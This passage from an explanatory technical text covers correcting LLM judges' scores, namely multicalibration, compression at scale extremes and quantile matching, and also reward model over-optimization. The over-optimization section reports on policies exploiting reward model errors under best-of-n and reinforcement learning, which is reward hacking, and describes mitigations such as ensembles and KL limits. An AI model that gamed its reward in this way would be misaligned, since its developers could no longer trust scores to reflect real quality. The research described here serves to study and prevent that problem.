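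The method is a compromise between fixed and freely estimated error rates. It uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, then finds the failure rate and the error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods such as PPI++. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30 percent at best. The largest gains came with few labels. A 9 percent reduction is about what 10 percent more human labels would achieve, so the method makes better use of a small sample but does not replace it. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to compute the estimate, which the paper's theory does not cover.

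All the corrections so far adjust an average, and most assume one set of error rates for all of a model's answers. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead corrects individual verdicts to make them right on average within many groups at once, which is called multicalibration. The judge compares two answers and states its confidence that people would prefer the first. Each group contains comparisons that a known bias could affect, such as those in which one answer is longer, comes first or comes from the judge's own family of models. Within each group, the researchers also look at different confidence levels separately, because errors at high and low confidence could otherwise cancel out.

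The procedure takes as input the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. It searches a human-labelled sample for groups where that confidence is consistently too high or too low, then adjusts the confidence for each group. Users don't have to specify the groups in advance, although doing so helps. Across five datasets, the procedure reduced the worst group error by a median of about 64 percent for position, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for model family. Adding an input for which answer was longer cut the remaining length error by a third on average. The share of correct verdicts rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and from 63 to 69 percent on the largest dataset.

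The gains depended on the amount of data. The worst position error fell to 2.8 percent in the largest dataset (73,900 comparisons) but was still 13.4 percent in the smallest (709). The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, because its bound on a group's error is divided by that group's share of the comparisons. Answers from a newly released model are an extreme case, because the paired sample contains none of them. The procedure can correct judgments of them only to the extent that they resemble answers people have already labelled.

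## LLM judges that give scores on a scale

Many LLM judges score an answer on a scale, such as 0 to 5 or 1 to 10, instead of marking it right or wrong. The reference is then a human score for the same answer. When a judge marks answers right or wrong, its fixed error rates compress a model's average score. A judge that uses a scale can also compress the scores of individual answers, either by rarely using the ends of the scale or by scoring most answers at one end.

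### The clock-drawing study

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs can score the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing 11:10, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A 1 means the clock is severely distorted, and a 4 means it is reasonably accurate.

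The drawings and their human scores came from a long-running US survey of people aged 65 and over. The researchers selected 597 of the images they had set aside for testing, 100 with each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 with a score of 0. Four LLMs received each image with a description of the six levels and returned a whole-number score. For comparison, the researchers trained several image models on the survey's other drawings. The best was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image in patches.

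| | Mean absolute error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.52 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% |

On these figures, GPT-5 comes close to a model trained for the task, but its errors at the ends of the scale are large. Of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, it scored 57 as 1 and 34 as 0. Of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5, it scored 60 as 4 and 22 as 5. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100. GPT-5's errors in the middle of the scale were smaller and went in both directions.

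Any judge's scores would show some of this compression toward the middle, because when the correct score is at the end of the scale, any error must be inward. The human scores also contain errors, so a drawing that a generous clinician scored 5 may really deserve a 4. The vision transformer is a useful baseline because it was evaluated on the same scale against the same human scores. Its scores erred toward the middle on 25.6 percent of drawings, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5, so the extra compression in GPT-5's scores is real but moderate.

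The researchers also tested GPT-5 on 386 drawings from a Thai clinical dataset, and it again raised low scores and lowered high ones. The effect is therefore not limited to the US survey, but both datasets use the same test and scale.

Two changes to GPT-5's prompt did not eliminate the effect. One added 30 scored example drawings, five for each level. The other removed the medical terms, in case they were causing the model to avoid extreme scores.

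| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Correct when human score is 0 | Correct when human score is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression is intrinsic to current models. The table supports this better at the bottom of the scale than at the top, where the share of correct scores ranged from 5 to 52 percent depending on the prompt.

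How much the compression matters depends on the use. The study counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 does not change the classification. It would matter to a doctor who wanted to know how severe the impairment was, or who was watching for a decline from 5 to 4.

### Why the average hides these errors

The balanced sample made the errors at 0 visible. The researchers had set aside about a fifth of the survey's 63,351 images, roughly 12,700. Only 97 of those, less than 1 percent, were drawings with a score of 0, so a random sample of 597 would have contained four or five of them. If a judge scored every 0 as a 1, its mean absolute error over all 12,700 images would rise by less than 0.01.

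Other summary figures hide the problem even in a balanced sample. The share of scores within one point of the reference counts a 0 scored as 1, or a 5 scored as 4, as a success. In the average signed error, overestimates at the bottom of the scale cancel underestimates at the top.

To fit a calibration curve as well, the developer would first have to weight the 597 drawings back to their usual proportions. A curve that predicts the reference score from the proxy score depends on the mix of cases, so one fitted to the balanced sample would predict far too many 0s in ordinary use.

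### Compression or lost information

Compression is harmless if a calibration curve can reverse it. Suppose a judge gives an average score of 3.6 to drawings that deserve a 4, and 4.1 to drawings that deserve a 5. A curve can stretch the half-point gap back to a full point. Stretching also doubles the scatter, so the correction works well if scores for equally good drawings vary by about 0.1 and badly if they vary by 0.5. If both groups always receive exactly 4, no curve can separate them, because a curve gives every 4 the same corrected value.

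GPT-5's scores for good drawings are close to that second case. The table's counts come from the study's confusion matrix, and the two approximate numbers are inferred from the study's screening figures.

| GPT-5's score | Human score 4 (100 drawings) | Human score 5 (100 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | about 20 | 18 |
| 4 | about 54 | 60 |
| 5 | 26 | 22 |

The two columns are almost the same, which suggests that GPT-5 could hardly tell the two groups apart with the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead infer, from the 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but got a 5, that GPT-5 can recognize top-quality drawings but tends not to score them that way. A curve that turned GPT-5's 4s into 5s would correct the scores of 60 drawings and make about 54 others wrong.

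A score of 0 from GPT-5 is a fairly reliable sign of a very poor drawing, since GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 2 of the drawings with a human score of 1. A score of 1 is ambiguous, because GPT-5 gave it to more than half of the drawings with a human score of 0 as well as to drawings that deserve a 1.

Some of the loss may come from requiring the judge to give a whole number. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible score before it produces one. If it gives 3 a probability of 40 percent and 4 a probability of 60 percent, the weighted average is 3.6, while the most likely score is 4. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested such weighted averages on pairs of answers, where the judge should score the preferred answer higher. Accuracy was up to 5 percentage points higher on average than with ordinary scores from 1 to 10, with ties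 broken at random. So the probabilities contain some information that whole numbers lose, though not much.

### Judges that overuse high scores

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score a better and a worse chatbot answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Unlike in the clock study, the scores crowded near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better answers often averaged above 8, and some of the largest judges gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8.

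Scores crowded near the top of the scale produce ties. Llama 3 70B, one of the more discerning judges, gave both answers the same score in about 42 percent of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27 percent, but the share of pairs in the wrong order, judged against GPT-4's preferences, rose from 7 to 12 percent. The researchers had no human scores for these pairs, so some of the high scores may be deserved. Even then, the ties are a problem because they don't show which answer is better.

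LLM judges can score the same material very differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range, while Alibaba's Qwen models gave most solutions close to 10. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge of AI-designed classroom activities scored every system near the maximum on several criteria, although expert teachers saw differences that its scores didn't show.

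Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small models score how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and compared the results with human scores. The models scored 45 to 67 percent of passages higher than people had, and only 5 to 12 percent lower. Part of this imbalance may come from the mix of passages, because a model can't give a lower score to a passage that people scored 0. The models mostly gave irrelevant passages a 1 or 2, and seldom a 3, so at the low end they behaved like GPT-5 with the worst clocks.

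People can avoid extreme scores too. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and an LLM judge rated how biased chatbot answers were. The human averages were higher than the judge's low scores and lower than its high scores. People may have been avoiding the extremes, but noise in the judge's scores would produce the same pattern, because the answers were grouped by those scores.

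Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may have learned an aversion to extreme scores from training on human preferences. They did not test this, and the Qwen judges' scores cluster near 10, which suggests that any such aversion isn't general. A developer can't assume that a new judge's scores will cluster in the middle of the scale or at an extreme.

### Compression and harshness in essay scoring

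Studies of essay scoring provide more evidence that LLM judges pull scores toward the middle. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 scored essays and tested it on 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model put 84.9 percent of medium essays in the right band, compared with 73.0 percent of high and 57.6 percent of low ones. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), two LLM grading systems often gave a 3 or 4 to essays that people had scored 5 or 6. They scored 8 and 12 percent of the 5s correctly without examples and 31 percent with them. As in the clock study, examples helped but did not solve the problem. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that most scores for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were near the middle, but some were inflated.

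A judge's harshness can also look like compression, because it lowers all scores and so makes top scores rare. Adding a constant to every score corrects harshness but not compression. Noise in the human scores can make even a perfect judge appear to compress them.

Sunkavalli (2026) separated these effects in an exploratory part of *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve LLMs scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The judges may have compressed the scale less severely than these gaps suggest, because each essay had only one recorded human score.

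Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. He grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the judges with the second person, whose errors were independent of the grouping. All 11 judges still showed compression in two of the sets. Compression was absent in the third set, and in the fourth, which contained long narratives, the typical judge's scores were spread out instead. In all four sets, every judge gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The clock study had only one human score per drawing, so this check wasn't possible there.

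### Quantile matching

One way to reverse compression is to make the judge's scores as spread out as the human scores. Quantile matching does this by replacing a score at the judge's 70th percentile, for example, with the score at the human 70th percentile. In symbols:

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(score))

F_J(score) is the share of the judge's scores at or below this one, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score at the same percentile.

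Suppose people score 100 answers and give 20 of them a 3, 50 a 4 and 30 a 5. If a judge scores every answer one point lower, quantile matching recovers all the human scores. If the judge instead gives the worst 20 answers a 3 and the other 80 a 4, every 4 is at the judge's 100th percentile, so quantile matching turns all 80 into 5s. This corrects the scores of the 30 answers that people gave a 5 but makes the scores of the 50 that they gave a 4 one point too high.

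*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared two versions of quantile matching with 15 other corrections. It used five datasets in which humans had scored chatbot answers, article summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. Four judges, including GPT-5 and the open model Kimi K3, supplied most of the 62,621 raw scores. The researchers kept 30 percent of the data for testing.

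Fourteen of the 17 methods reduced error by a statistically significant amount. Quantile matching reduced the median of the mean absolute errors from about 0.77 to 0.53 and best reproduced the overall distribution of human scores. Averaging the human scores of the labelled examples whose judge scores were nearest reduced the error slightly more, to 0.52. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.57 but made the distribution less like the human one than before correction, because it shrinks the spread, as does any fit that predicts the reference from the proxy.

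The study does not report errors separately for each human score, so it does not show whether the corrections work at the ends of the scale. A close match between distributions shows that the corrected scores contain about the right number of 5s, but those 5s may belong to the wrong answers.

Sunkavalli's results are less favourable to quantile matching. With 100 human-scored Brazilian essays to fit each correction, the root mean square error fell from 191 points to 160 after subtracting a constant, 154 with a straight line and 178 with quantile matching. He attributes the last figure to overfitting, but it is about what one would expect with unlimited data. For a best-fitting straight line and for a correction that matches the human spread, the expected errors are:

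straight line: SD × √(1 − r²)

matched spread: SD × √(2 − 2r)

SD is the standard deviation of the human scores, about 180 points here, and r is the correlation between judge and human scores, which averaged 0.515. The formulas give errors of 154 and 177 points, the larger one for matching the spread. Matching the spread reduces accuracy because it stretches the judge's errors along with its useful signal. The gap between the methods was smaller in the study by Subasic and colleagues, which used a five-point scale and absolute errors. Quantile matching did slightly better there than a straight line, with an error of 0.53 against 0.55.

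A straight line that predicts human scores is better for estimating the score of a single answer. But it pulls predictions toward the average, which makes extreme scores too rare, so quantile matching is better for estimating what share of answers people would score 5.

### Correcting the scale and correcting the ranking

In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the corrections fixed the scale of the scores but left most of the ranking errors in place. The median rank correlation with human scores, which measures how well two sets of scores agree on order, was 0.494 both before and after correction. A correction curve that never decreases can turn two different scores into a tie, but it can't reverse their order. Some of the methods could reorder scores, but the median correlation still did not change.

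This limits how much additional human scores can reduce the error. For methods fitted to the whole training set at once, ten times as many human scores reduced the error by only 4.3 percent. On the Brazilian essays, subtracting a constant estimated from 10 human-scored essays gave an error of 167 points, and using 100 essays lowered it only to 160.

The scale matters a great deal for decisions that depend on a threshold. With the pass mark at 600, one harsh judge failed 56 percent of all the Brazilian essays when human graders had passed them. Shifting the judge's scores by a constant reduced this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed when they should have failed. Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between the judge and the human graders about which essays are better. A monotone curve doesn't help a developer who uses the judge to choose the best of several answers,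 because that choice depends only on the ranking.

Improving the ranking requires new information about each item, such as the judge's probabilities or scored examples in the prompt. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) uses a second model from the same family as the judge to cancel biases that the two share. For judges of summaries, this raised the rank correlation with human scores by up to a relative 11.7 percent, averaged over different score ranges.

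A correction to the scale may also stop working when the judge or the scale changes. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points, so a curve fitted to the older version would have left the newer version's scores that much lower relative to human scores. Fitting a new correction to 100 human-scored essays removed the average shift. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the human and LLM averages was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on one from 0 to 10. On open-ended tasks, changing only the scale often changed how an LLM scored an item relative to the other items, so a developer can't convert a curve from one scale to another by multiplying.

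## Reward models under optimization

The graders described so far score answers that already exist. Developers also use automated graders to decide which answers an AI system gives, and a grader used in this way is called a reward model. To build one, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people pick the better answer in each pair, and train a language model to give every answer a numerical score. The standard method fits the scores to people's choices with this formula:

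probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The score is the proxy measurement and human preference is the reference.

Unlike an air sensor measuring smoke, a reward model affects what it measures, because developers keep the outputs that score high or train the AI system to produce more like them. This optimization creates extreme scores by finding both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term reward over-optimization for cases where the score keeps improving during training but actual quality eventually gets worse.

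### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The AI system writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the quality of the answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.55. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so the selected answer has an average quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 if a perfect grader had selected it.

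In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove that when quality and error are independent and normal, the expected quality at a given score is the reference-on-proxy estimate, which here has a slope of 0.5. More selection therefore always raises expected quality, though the error slows the improvement. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the top-scoring answer's average score rises to 5.45 and its average quality to 2.72.

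### An experiment with a model in place of people

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI found that quality does rise and then fall under optimization. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the reference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy (the model that writes the answers) against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

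They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become and averages this over the new policy's answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and zero as the average score of the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

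best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method.

The table shows one best-of-n curve with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and an assumed rise of 2 in the proxy score for each unit of d.

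| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 8.0 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and its height is α²/4β, which is 1. At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than a single random one, although their proxy score is twice what it was at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. (That formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

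The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the shape of the curve than a good fit to the original data. But the curve describes only averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

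With larger proxy models, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved results, but repeating the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

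Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to ordinary noise. They think the β term comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops being useful.

The gold model makes the experiment practical, but it leaves out one source of error. People sometimes prefer answers that only look good, and a policy can exploit that too. The measured decline reflects only the gap between the proxy and the gold model.

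### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when selecting for a high score stops producing quality. They treat the score as quality plus error and calculate the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Other distributions, including the normal, are light-tailed.

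Suppose the reward model's error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of selected outputs rises without limit as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, average quality eventually falls back to that of unselected outputs.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an output's quality and an error. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x³. An output of ordinary quality can score 20 if its error is about 20, which happens about once in 8,000 outputs. An output with a quality of 10 and an error of 10 would also score 20, but the probability of a quality that high is less than 1 in 10²². Nearly every output that scores above 20 is therefore of ordinary quality and has a large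 error.

Heavy tails also defeat the usual safeguard, a penalty or cap on the KL divergence. Suppose one output in a billion has a score of a million because of an error. A policy that produces such outputs once in 10,000 times will have an average score about 100 points higher. Its KL divergence is only about 0.001, and its average quality is practically unchanged, since 9,999 of every 10,000 answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score such policies exist for any desired average score and any KL limit above zero. They do not show whether training would find them.

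They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The scores of randomly sampled text looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best they found scored only about 2 points above average, and it was so improbable that a policy could not have produced it even 1 percent of the time without a large KL divergence. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

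If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the first theorem seems to predict that quality should keep rising, yet Gao's experiments found a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. They give a counterexample in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs with a quality between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is zero. The score is then right on average at every level of quality, and the errors are light-tailed. But an output can score above 5 either by having a quality above 5 or by being an ordinary output with a large error, and the second is almost 19,000 times as common. However high the threshold, average quality does not rise above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is 1, because among outputs with noisy scores, those with a quality close to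 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

In the counterexample, quality stops rising, but Gao found that it falls. Quality can fall if the features that raise the error also make the output worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is the case, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find such errors in the open models.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how light-tailed scores can produce a rise followed by a fall. They consider questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each kind are normally distributed. Best-of-n succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. When n is small, the kind with the higher average score tends to win. When n is very large, the kind with the larger standard deviation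 wins. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves and then falls toward zero. The two maxima are about equal at:

n = e^(difference in means² / (2 × difference in standard deviations²))

If right answers score 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 90 answers. If right answers score 2 points higher, it gives about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how many of the answers are right.

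### Why an earlier calibration can fail

A developer might fit a calibration curve to ordinary outputs and use it to correct the scores of optimized ones. In the best-of-n example with independent normal errors, this works for answers to a single prompt, because selection depends only on the score and so doesn't change the expected quality at any given score.

A curve fitted across many prompts can overstate the gain from best-of-n selection. Suppose average quality between prompts, quality within each prompt, and the proxy's error all have a variance of 1. Across all answers, the slope of the reference-on-proxy fit is 2/3. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, where the right slope is 1/2. With 100 answers per prompt, the curve predicts a quality gain of 2.36, while the real gain is 1.77.

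Training changes the outputs themselves, which can cause much larger errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose such a model overrates these answers by 3 points, and they make up 1 percent of answers before training. The average error is then 0.03 points, which a developer can subtract. If training raises that share to 80 percent, the corrected scores will be 2.37 points too high on average. The inverted fit would not help either, because the errors have changed even among answers of the same quality. Testing the mean residual would reveal the problem only if the labelled answers came from the trained policy.

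Even then, an average may hide the reward model's errors. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot optimized against a visual reward model succeeded at its task more often, while one specific kind of failure also became more common. The reward model misjudged these failures, but the overall figures did not show it.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples also doesn't reliably predict how well it will train policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges of creative writing from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and used the judges' preferences to train policies. A larger Qwen3 model served as the gold model. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested. But policies trained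 with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings.

Accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from 79.2 percent to 82.3 percent between two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the later version trained a worse policy. In another run with a trained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that later step, a policy trained with an untrained judge was rated 542, although its peak had been lower.

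The comparison between kinds of judges is less certain than it appears from the counts. The two kinds had different training methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge and may have favored the same outputs as similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used another judge to compare 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred the output from a policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, which is close to even. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from such a policy at its peak began with the same line.

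A new calibration curve can improve the estimate of how good the selected outputs are, but it does not improve the reward model's ranking of outputs. To get better outputs, the developer has to change the reward model or the amount of optimization. Recent experiments on these changes used open policy models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

### Combining several reward models

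A policy can exploit an error in one reward model more easily than an error in several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average of the five
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the five scores

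They used a setup like Gao's but mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the second and third methods showed no over-optimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. One reward model with a very large error can raise an average but not the minimum.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

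The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. If all five reward models overrate long answers, they will agree, and neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement will correct the error. Shared mistakes are likely when the models have the same base model and training data, as Coste's did.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a more varied ensemble of four language models from different developers on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence the models expressed in the solution. Averaging made the reward smoother, but with extended training the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. Variety alone is therefore not enough to prevent this problem, though the experiment did not test the cautious methods. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained, so its confidence was not an independent check.

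### Limiting the optimization

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can stop near the peak. In Gao's reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Training settled closer to the initial policy, but the gold score at any given distance from that policy was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

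A limit on optimization can also be too strict. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The gold rating peaked at about 360 with the strongest penalty and at 1,122 with the weakest, so the strongest penalty prevented optimization that would have raised the gold rating further.

How much optimization is safe depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. They derive a limit on the gain in quality that is proportional to:

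√(the smaller of log(number of comparisons) and the KL divergence)

The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the limit would require roughly squaring that number, for example from 1,000 to 1 million.

The measured peaks fit the square root of the logarithm closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for error-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data clearly show diminishing returns, but they only weakly favour the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm. The measurements are of the peak's height, whereas the rule for setting the limit comes from the theory.

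Yano and colleagues propose a way to find the stopping point without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled answers, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the right answers, and calculate the turning point from their formula. That assumption would fail if the reward model scored wrong answers higher on average, which is when stopping early matters most.

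### New labels for high-scoring outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people label outputs from the optimized policy and then retrain the reward model on them. These outputs include the extreme cases that an ordinary sample lacks.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeating this process during reinforcement learning. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score would be β × d × log k higher than with one round. Four rounds would add about 1.39 × β × d. New labels would not remove the loss from ordinary noise. The researchers did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

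*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to concentrate on the best outputs. Under the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy increases an output's probability exponentially with its score. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the factor by which the probability increases is e⁵, or about 148, times as large for an output scoring 1 as for one scoring 0.5. Errors among the highest scores therefore matter most. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10 percent correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, while one that reversed the order at the top eventually caused quality to collapse.

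Reward model errors at lower scores can still do some harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad output a mediocre score can slow learning, because the policy may stall near that output before finding a better one.

Zhang and colleagues tested a substitute for human feedback, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a list of grading criteria for each prompt, then compared two of the best available answers and added criteria that distinguished them. A smaller model used the criteria to score answers during the training of a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of a stronger Qwen3 model.

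| Criteria | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing excellent answers helped more than comparing good ones, as the theory predicts. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, some of the improvement could reflect its preferences. Two benchmarks with criteria from human experts are a more independent check. Between the first and last rows of the table, the policy's score rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on the health benchmark and from 0.27 to 0.30 on the finance benchmark.

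## Test suites and answer keys in hard benchmarks

A program can check the answers in some benchmarks, so they need no human or LLM judge. A coding benchmark runs tests on the model's code, and a mathematics benchmark compares the model's answer with an answer key. These graders apply the same rule every time, but people wrote the tests and keys, and some tests and keys contain mistakes. These mistakes can have a large effect on a strong model's score, though they have little effect on a weak model's.

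### How a coding benchmark marks a patch

SWE-bench, from 2023, is a widely used example. Its problems come from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that a programmer resolved with a patch (a set of changes to the code). The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own patch. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue, while the rest passed on the old code and should still pass. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

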